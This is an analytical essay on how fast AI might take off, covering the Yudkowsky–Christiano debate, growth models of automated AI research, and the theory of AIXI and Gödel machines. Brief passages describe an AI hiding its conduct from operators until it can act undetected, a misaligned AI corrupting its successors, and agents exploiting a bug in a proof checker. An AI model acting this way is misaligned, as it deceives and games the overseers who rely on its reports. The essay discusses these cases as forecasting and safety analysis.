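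| AlphaZero, which learned several board games, may have been a jump | One case is weak evidence about the rest of AI | No |
| An AI that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | People can often use a machine's strengths before then | No |
| Steady progress may cross a line where the payoff leaps | Developers will spend more to cross a valuable line | Only if the payoff depends on an AI acting on its own goals |
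| Overtaking humans may matter more than any earlier step | People vary in skill, and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times | No |

Nine of the eleven reasons don't involve an ideal agent, and the other two involve one only in some versions. The number of reasons doesn't show how much weight people gave each one, and Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a great deal of weight in 2008. But by 2018 someone could reject everything he had written about self-rewriting programs and still have plenty of other reasons to expect a jump. Someone could also believe in ideal agents and accept AI Impacts' answers.

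A jump in payoffs can lead to a jump in spending. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew at just over 500. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on a gun that fired that fast. Bullet speed and price would both jump, and buyers would get about the same value for money as before. AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and isn't sure how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that gunmakers know what speed they need to reach, and Yudkowsky doubted that AI developers would know the equivalent.

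### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

People who argued about a "hard takeoff" often had two different events in mind, either of which can happen without the other. Garfinkel (2020) named them sudden emergence and explosive aftermath in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. In sudden emergence, AGI abruptly follows AI systems of little consequence. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* calls this a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. In an explosive aftermath, AGI already exists and its abilities then increase very quickly.

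Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had found the classic arguments convincing when he first read them. But he told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that many of them assumed a "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI does only narrow jobs for years and hardly changes the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Writers had discussed at length whether such a system would quickly become superintelligent, but had mostly taken its sudden arrival for granted.

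Good's 1965 argument fits this description exactly, since it starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone. The description is less fair to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that computers were already fast enough and only the right program was missing. That was a reason to expect sudden emergence, though he had little evidence for it. Most of what he wrote about an AI with access to its own code concerns what happens after a capable AI emerges, because the AI has to be good at programming before such access is much use. So the picture of an ideal agent supports what people had already argued about the period after emergence, but gives much less support to the claim that emergence would be sudden.

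Garfinkel sketched an alternative that he called smooth expansion. Each year AI can do more of the tasks people do, and individual systems become more general, more independent and able to plan further ahead. Eventually one system can do everything a person can, but by then it is already far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems exist. He thought that if progress were smooth, people would see mild versions of any safety problem before the severe ones, and would have more time to build institutions to deal with them. He didn't think this would solve everything, and pointed to climate change as a problem people saw coming and still handled badly.

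Garfinkel also thought the classic arguments had too little to do with how researchers build AI. They relied on loose ideas such as goals and intelligence, and on thought experiments that even the writers who used them called unrealistic. By his account, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on how to give an AI goals, but it spends only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which was by then a main method for training advanced systems. He admitted that complaints like these are reasons to be suspicious of an argument but don't show where it goes wrong.

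### Yudkowsky's replies of 2021

Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano in a chat room. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. An early AI could have 95 per cent of the technology and almost none of the impact, just as chimpanzees, in his view, have most of a human's brain technology. He asked for a company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or a currency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He added that the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

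Amazon and Bitcoin are weak examples. A company's value depends on beating its competitors, and one firm can end up with most of a market even if the technology has improved gradually. Yudkowsky accepted that a whole industry, unlike a single firm, sometimes makes money before its greatest invention. The Wright brothers are a better example, because an aeroplane that can't stay in the air is almost useless, however many of its parts are right.

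His second reply was that the world contains thresholds even when technology improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait to act until it can hide everything. The operators would see no gradual increase in bad behaviour. They might see a weaker AI avoid actions they disapprove of and conclude that it was safe.

This part of the 2021 case depends heavily on the idealized-agent picture. The AI needs a lasting goal that its operators would object to, and enough understanding of them and of itself to know when it can get away with acting on that goal. A less coherent AI would probably misbehave too early and get caught. With a more coherent AI, smooth progress in ability could still lead to a sudden event. But the jump would be in behaviour, not ability, so it doesn't show that AI would leap above its earlier trend.

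Yudkowsky also expected world output to stay on its usual path until the end, because regulation and bureaucracy limit growth more than a lack of cleverness does. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so faster design would save almost no time. He expected laws to stop AIs from building houses just as they stop people. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky seriously thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Christiano replied that AI could speed up the making of factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that some countries would surely allow it.

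If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, economic output would be a poor measure of AI's abilities, and a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even after years of smooth technical progress. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of minds. It also gives little reason to expect a jump in ability, since useful AI systems would exist but people wouldn't be allowed to use them.

Yudkowsky also argued that progress could jump because developers may not know which path leads to AGI. Christiano assumed that competitors would already be spending heavily on anything close to the right approach, but Yudkowsky thought important inventions often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. When the Wright brothers built their plane, plenty of people were spending money on ways to travel, but few were spending it on flight. So Yudkowsky thought someone could put a billion dollars into the right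 kind of AI before anyone else had put in a hundred million. Christiano repeated his point about Go, that a crowded field leaves few easy gains. This disagreement is about how well markets find good ideas and has little to do with views about ideal agents.

Christiano argued that AI should overtake human researchers at improving AI when it is about as fast as they are, and that it might then take a year to become twice as useful, rather than ten seconds. A system that could improve itself explosively in a month would come years before one that could do it in a day, so the slower system would start the explosion. However, he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day changed their minds.

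The two sides also disagreed about what to measure. In comments Alexander quotes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used perplexity to predict which abilities would appear when. Yudkowsky said this made gradualism a shell game that substitutes a smooth curve nobody cares about for the abilities people care about. Christiano offered to predict whatever measure Yudkowsky preferred, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. That is a good answer for abilities people can measure in advance, but not for one like escaping human control, which has no price or past trend.

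### What would count against each view

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming past surprises as victories without saying beforehand what he expected. Their chat does contain some commitments, though Yudkowsky stated most of his loosely:

| Possible observation before superintelligence | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | Probable | Very unlikely |
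| World output grows 10 per cent in a year because of AI | Very likely | Possible, and a point in Christiano's favour |
| Companies spend trillions of dollars on AI research and earn trillions from AI | Expected | Nearly ruled out |
| AI gradually takes over AI research | Expected | Doubtful |
| A new AI product goes from nothing to $100 billion a year | A surprise | Not expected, because of regulation |
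| The decisive AI comes from an approach few people had invested in | Nearly ruled out | Quite possible, especially if it comes soon |

Christiano's view is easier to test because he expects large, visible changes years before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived while the economy still looked ordinary, he would be wrong. Yudkowsky expects a break only at the end, so his view is compatible with nearly any amount of smooth progress before it. Alexander says the two worlds look the same until you are dead. The main exception is the trillions in spending and revenue, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The next day he said he was willing to discuss such a world, but not to treat it as the default. The two later found one nearer-term question to bet on, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

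In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research, and his forecast assumed that spending would build up over time. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending instead jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year.

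## The view that research feedback can give a fast takeoff without an ideal agent

Christiano expected AI to take over the work of improving AI without any break in the trend, but a takeoff without a break can still be fast. Several economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how fast, using economists' models of ordinary technological progress. In these models, as in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems join the workforce that builds their successors. On this view, a fast takeoff requires AI that is good at research, and research whose returns don't fall too quickly. The AI doesn't need a goal of its own or an understanding of its own code.

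### From Bostrom's formula to a growth equation

In 2014, Bostrom proposed that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). The formula doesn't require a self-improving agent, because human engineers can also supply the effort. But Bostrom kept two parts of the ideal-agent view. He measured a single system's intelligence with one number, and he expected effort to rise steeply because that system would eventually do most of the work of improving itself.

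The formula gives no forecast until someone says how effort and recalcitrance change as AI improves. Let A be the ability of AI, starting at 1, with time in years, and suppose AI does all the research, so that effort equals A. If recalcitrance stays the same, A grows at a rate of A. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of A, the rate is A divided by √A, or A^0.5. If recalcitrance falls with the square root instead, the rate is A^1.5. All three are cases of one equation:

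dA/dt = A^p

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When p is 0.5, the first three doublings take ten, fourteen and twenty months. When p is 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. When p is 1.5, the first three doublings take seven, five and three and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Solomonoff's 1985 equations behave much like the case where p is 2.

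Each of these curves is smooth until it reaches infinity, if it ever does. Even in the last column, AI reaches 16 at eighteen months, 100 less than four months later and 400 five weeks after that. People would have AI at every level in between, though not for long, so this takeoff is fast but has no jump. It would also be hard to predict from early measurements, because after three months the three curves are at 1.27, 1.28 and 1.31.

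Bostrom's own example was of explosive growth. As the philosopher David Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence in the example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom also drew a curve that rises from human level to superintelligence, but *Superintelligence 6* treats its shape as an illustration, not a prediction. To make a prediction, he needed reasons to think that recalcitrance would stay low. He suggested, for instance, that engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could quickly simplify the copy, and that an AI trained on a small database could go on to learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both suggestions plausible but replies that they show only that the first improvements might be quick, not that recalcitrance would stay low all the way to superintelligence.

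### Returns to software research

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought looked for a version of recalcitrance that they could estimate from data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains it with a toy example in which the number of chips stays fixed. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

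Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second instead takes three papers and the third four and a half, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, because the workforce has doubled.

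Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If nothing is lost when many researchers work in parallel, p in the growth equation equals 2 − 1/r, so the three columns of the table correspond to r values of 2/3, 1 and 2.

A takeoff can be fast even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought guesses that the best AI has been improving by roughly that much each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The improvement in this example would come when AI could already do all the work of an AI laboratory.

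Forethought estimated r at 0.5 to 2, after allowing for the fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started with image-recognition programs, whose training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets developers build more capable AI, and to 4 because developers keep improving a model after its main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because a fixed number of chips limits experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Their median is only 0.2 above the threshold of 1, and each of the five adjustments is larger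 than that, so the data barely favour acceleration over a fizzle.

Their forecast begins when a laboratory can replace each researcher with thirty equally capable AIs that think thirty times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they guess that software would improve only about 8 times as fast as before, with a range of 2 to 32. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, and experiments still take computing power. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

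| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year unless somebody finds a radically new approach to AI. They are more cautious than Bostrom, who thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible, and Yudkowsky, who in 2013 allowed that it could take seconds.

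With Davidson and Houlden's median values, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up and little from the feedback loop. They assume software has been doubling every three months. At eight times that pace it would double in about eleven days, and the next doubling would take about 3 per cent less time. Progress would start to slow after training efficiency had improved by a few factors of ten. The eightfold speed-up is a sudden increase in the rate of progress, not in ability. They also ran a version in which AI takes over the research gradually, and reached the same broad conclusion.

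Acceleration is more likely if AI also improves the chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give software alone about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration, chip design alone 65 per cent, chip production by robots 80 per cent, and all three together about 90 per cent. These figures don't account for regulation or anything else people might do to slow AI down. They also don't cover how soon anyone would notice the acceleration, and a new kind of chip factory takes far longer to build than a new program takes to write.

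### How long each generation takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, centres on that delay. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in generations, each of which takes time to design and train. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each generation shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. If generations never get shorter than some minimum, ability stays finite at every date, however much each generation adds.

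If p is again 1.5, but each generation lasts three months and grows throughout at the rate its predecessor set, A is about 18 after two years instead of infinite. A year later it is about 1,700. Growth is still faster than exponential, since the first generation adds 25 per cent to ability and the twelfth multiplies it more than fivefold. Ord thinks that if each generation's gains grow faster than ability itself, we should by default expect this kind of growth, which is faster than any exponential but has no date at which it becomes infinite.

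The example also shows how research feedback could produce something close to a jump. The last four generations in those three years score 37, 92, 312 and 1,692. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted the last figure, so it fits the trend, but no AI would ever have scored 600 or 1,000. Ord warns that with larger gains per release, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power. Christiano's argument for continuity assumes that somebody builds a slightly worse version first, but here the previous version could score only about a fifth as high.

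The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for the successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to months for a better main training run, to seconds for the software that guides a model through a task. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains early. He thinks a plausible explosion would start from today's exponential growth and speed up as AI shortens the generations. Growth would then continue at a steady, much higher exponential rate before leveling off.

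Ord also doubts that measurements could settle the matter in advance. If some measure of AI rose by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, people who had read the economic models might conclude that it would reach infinity in a finite time. It wouldn't, even if the pattern went on forever. Weak returns at one stage can also give way to strong returns at another, so an estimate of r above or below 1 over a few years is only limited evidence about what happens later.

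### More copies or better minds

In most of these models, an AI that becomes twice as efficient counts as two AIs. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. A model that adds all labour into a single total also implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

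An explosion then needs both capability and efficiency to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, with a threshold of 1 as before. The estimate for capability is well above the threshold, at 3.45, though the 95 per cent range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and 85 per cent in the fifth where it grows fastest.

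These figures don't show whether the loop can already sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain per point at roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and think it is rising. They also reject Good's inference, because in their models progress can slow even when AI does all the research.

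### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks growth assumptions like these are far too generous. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he gives five reasons to doubt it:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth at an accelerating rate is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
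- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's steps become faster and the rest can't, the program speeds up at most tenfold.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that a densely packed chip gives off.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Weather forecasts, like the chess ratings that Yudkowsky cited, have improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

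Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law. The research effort needed to sustain it grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times in those years, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors (r ≈ 5). This agrees with Forethought's estimate for recent AI chips. Thorstad is right that returns diminished, but they stayed far above the level at which progress would have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research. Drug research probably falls below that level, so whether this feedback would accelerate AI progress depends on which field AI research resembles.

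Even if AI research reached the tenfold limit and never accelerated again, Ord notes, it would make a decade's worth of progress every year. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale measures how much better an AI would be at research, so I don't think chess ratings can settle the question for either side.

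Thorstad's better argument is that the growth might not last long enough. Davidson and colleagues offer human population as an example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 60 to double from 1.6 billion. Thorstad treats population as a warning, because a famous 1960 model projected from such figures that it would become infinite by 2026, and the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Growth in AI could level off too, and even a mild decline in returns adds up over many rounds of improvement.

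Davidson and Houlden accept this. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They guess that those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away when AI first takes over the research. They call that distance a massive uncertainty, and their estimate of the chance of ten years' progress in one year depends heavily on it. Thorstad's objections are therefore strong against Bostrom's example, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in eighteen months, but much weaker against three years' progress in one year.

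### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and an automated workforce could grow much faster than the supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages, and the amount and price of computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two of the companies appear only in the last few years, so there are just 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

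They wanted to know the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If the price of computing power halved compared with wages, a company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much computing power per researcher. With an elasticity of zero, it would keep the ratio the same, because researchers would be no use without matching experiments. In their model, an elasticity above 1 makes an explosion on a fixed number of chips plausible. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, in which case human researchers could have caused one on their own.

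Their two estimates support opposite answers. When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so thinking could replace experiments fairly easily. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, which need more computing power as the models grow, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

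Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and the data aren't good enough to tell. They had one published figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, a ratio of one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the second result could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates.

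Their question remains open because the other forecasts assume an answer to it. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly 1, between the two results. Tadepalli leaves out experiments and models only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. Forethought suggests ways to do research with less computing power for experiments, such as testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if the second result is closer to the truth, a vast automated workforce would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish, and a fast takeoff would be delayed until more chips were available.

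### Speed without a jump, recursion without a self-rewriting agent

People who hold this view agree with Yudkowsky that AI improving AI could compress years of progress into months, even with no new chips. They also agree with Christiano that this needs no break in the trend. Forethought says its analysis does not depend on any discontinuous jump in ability, only on ordinary improvements in software feeding back into themselves. On this view, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can be certain about the speed, because it depends on returns that nobody has measured well.

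It also gives a different account of what improves itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop as a property of a whole research system, which can include human researchers, laboratories and computers. He describes it with a reproduction number, much like the k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The threshold for R is 1, as it is for k. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so progress can be fast even if the loop doesn't sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop may also look unremarkable at first. The loop's speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. If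 R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, a gain needs at least 1.9 years to double, however much research people do.

The loop can also run across laboratories. Suppose there are two, and each gain leads to only 0.7 of a further gain in the same laboratory, so progress in either one alone would die out. If each gain also leads to 0.5 of a gain at the other laboratory, through published papers or shared tools, the two together have an R of 1.2. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to pull ahead because it could use its own discoveries far more easily than it could trade them. In Burtsev's model, the sharing that Hanson thought would hold a leader back can make the takeoff possible, and the takeoff would then be global instead of local.

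These models also make idealized assumptions. They summarize ability in one number, or two in Tadepalli's case, which Hanson would probably find as doubtful as Yudkowsky's single scale of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. But none of these assumptions concerns an AI's goals, or whether it understands its own code. Goals matter for a different danger that Ord mentions, that one misaligned AI in the loop could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

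## Whether the mathematics of ideal agents implies a jump

Economists' growth equations describe how fast AI improves but leave out its goals. The mathematics of ideal agents deals with goals, beliefs and self-modification. It would imply a jump only if it related an agent's ability now to its ability later and showed a huge gain with no useful systems in between.

### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of the best possible learner. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. It marks down programs that fit badly with what it observes, then takes the action that leads to the most reward on average across the rest. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Shane Legg used the same idea to give any agent π an intelligence score:

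Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ, scaled to keep the score between 0 and 1. AIXI is the agent with the highest score.

Suppose only two environments still fit what AIXI has seen, one with a 10-bit program and the other with a 12-bit program. AIXI gives the one with the shorter program four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. AIXI has one action left, and it can pull either a red lever or a blue one. The red lever gives a reward of 5 in the likelier environment and nothing in the other, while the blue lever gives 3 in both. The expected reward is 4 for red and 3 for blue, so AIXI pulls the red lever.

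The definition doesn't account for the computation that thinking requires, and no computer could run AIXI. It also leaves out that a real agent is part of the world. AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so it can't recognize itself in any of them. An agent like this might drop an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't connect the computer with its own thinking, which critics call the anvil problem. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky called AIXI progress partly because it let people state such objections precisely.

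AIXI also cannot take off. It learns more about its environment over time, but its method of learning is the best possible from the start and never changes. Only agents that fall short of AIXI can improve how they learn, and the definition of AIXI doesn't describe how they would reach that ideal.

Some computable programs approximate AIXI and get better with more computing power. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. In a search through all programs of a given length, each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so ten extra bits make the search about a thousand times as long. Taken alone, this suggests slow progress. Cleverer searches do much better, but the theory doesn't show how quickly people will find them.

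### What AIXI's inventor expected

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thought this century might see a technological explosion that deserves the name "singularity", but he didn't derive this from AIXI. The argument he found most compelling was Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's, in which AIs take over the research that doubles the speed of computers. His default scenario was a society of competing and cooperating agents in a virtual world, running on ever more powerful hardware.

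Like Chalmers, Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If the computers run the whole virtual world twice as fast, its inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to have slowed down, and they make the same decisions. If the extra computing power goes into running more inhabitants, each of them stays about as clever as before, though their society may invent things faster. Hutter thought his scenario would inevitably bring a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

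Hutter wrote that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. In 2008 Yudkowsky had expected almost the opposite, that the right program could take off on computers people already owned. Hutter gave no calculation for his view, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's. But it shows that someone who knows the theory of ideal agents as well as anyone can still reject the premise that Yudkowsky's predicted jump most depended on.

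The intelligence score also has a maximum, but whether this rules out an explosion depends on the scale. Hutter explained this using chess. Perfect chess exists in theory, so suppose a perfect program scores 1 and the best program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. If we instead measure programs by 1/(1 − score), a score of 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the perfect program is infinitely good. Hutter thought the original scale more sensible, since going from 0.998 to 0.999 makes a program only slightly better. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) similarly points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

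A jump on one scale can therefore be a small step on another, and the theory doesn't determine which scale measures what AI can do to the world. Hutter allowed that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide who survives. He also couldn't rule out that humans are already close to maximum intelligence, though he doubted it.

### A known endpoint and an unknown path

Hutter and Legg both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind. It places AI systems on a continuum of intelligence. AGI, roughly as capable as a median human, is partway along. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further along and could outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AIXI is at the far end, which real systems can approach but never reach.

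The theory describes the endpoint well, but Genewein and colleagues have to use measured trends to estimate how fast AI will progress. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. They are uncertain how much ability each tenfold increase will bring.

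They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They think the last route is poorly understood and could lead to explosive progress, progress that quickly tapers off, or anything in between. Shortages of data, money or energy might slow progress, and so might the difficulty of evaluating systems that outperform people. They treat the importance of each obstacle as an open research question. They don't rule out further acceleration, but suggest that progress may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single jump when AGI arrives.

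They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The theory does support the view that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Anyone who expects a takeoff must hold that view, whether they expect it to take a weekend or a century.

### The Gödel machine

Unlike AIXI, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite itself. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its environment, its utility function and its own initial code. It tries out possible rewrites and looks for a proof of this statement:

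utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and searching further

When it finds such a proof, it switches. The new code can replace anything in the old, including the program that searches for proofs.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left to run and earns 1 point per step. It could adopt a rewrite that would end the search and earn 2 points per step, for a total of 2,000. If another 100 steps of searching would turn up a program that earns 3 points per step, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The machine can't prove that the rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. If the better program would take 800 steps to find, waiting is worth 800 + 200 × 3 = 1,400, and the machine switches once it proves that the rewrite is better.

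Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem guarantees that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for its searcher to produce another. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be better. The proof is short because the option of searching further already includes every rewrite the machine might find later.

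The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, not how many it makes or how much they help. It would hold for a machine that became a thousand times better on its first day, for one that improved by 1 per cent a year, and for one that never found a proof. The last case is possible, since Schmidhuber shows that in some environments the machine can't prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

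A second theorem does concern the speed of the proof search. The search divides its time among all the candidate programs, giving more to shorter ones, because there is no way to tell in advance which program will find the proof the machine needs. It finds the proof within a constant multiple of the time the right program would have taken alone. In a language with ten instructions, that multiple is about 100,000 if the right program is five instructions long. If the program is twenty instructions long, the multiple is about 10^20, so a proof it would find in a microsecond could take the search about three million years.

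Schmidhuber expects the machine to avoid such delays by finding easy proofs first. It might soon prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of its own searcher is worth the brief interruption. If the machine could do this repeatedly, the search would get faster and faster, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it can. The mathematics also allows a jump, in which the machine searches for years and then replaces its entire code with something far better, but doesn't make this likely.

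Engineers have largely stopped requiring proof that a rewrite is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, and report that today's self-improving systems test changes on benchmarks instead. They find that most of these systems soon stop improving.

Tests can also give wrong results. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A self-improving AI with a faulty checker could adopt one worthless change after another, so the time it takes to build reliable tests may limit how fast it improves.

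### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In a 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an agent that acts only on proof can approve a successor built like itself. A design "tiles" if it repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The main difficulty comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let T be a formal proof system that can express statements about its own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic with the rules of logic. Ideally, T could prove, for every statement S, that "if T proves S, then S is true". Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this about a given S only if it can already prove S. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2, and its proofs would be worthless. So if T is consistent, it can't even prove that it will never prove 1 = 2.

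This is a problem for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself:

1. The parent agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
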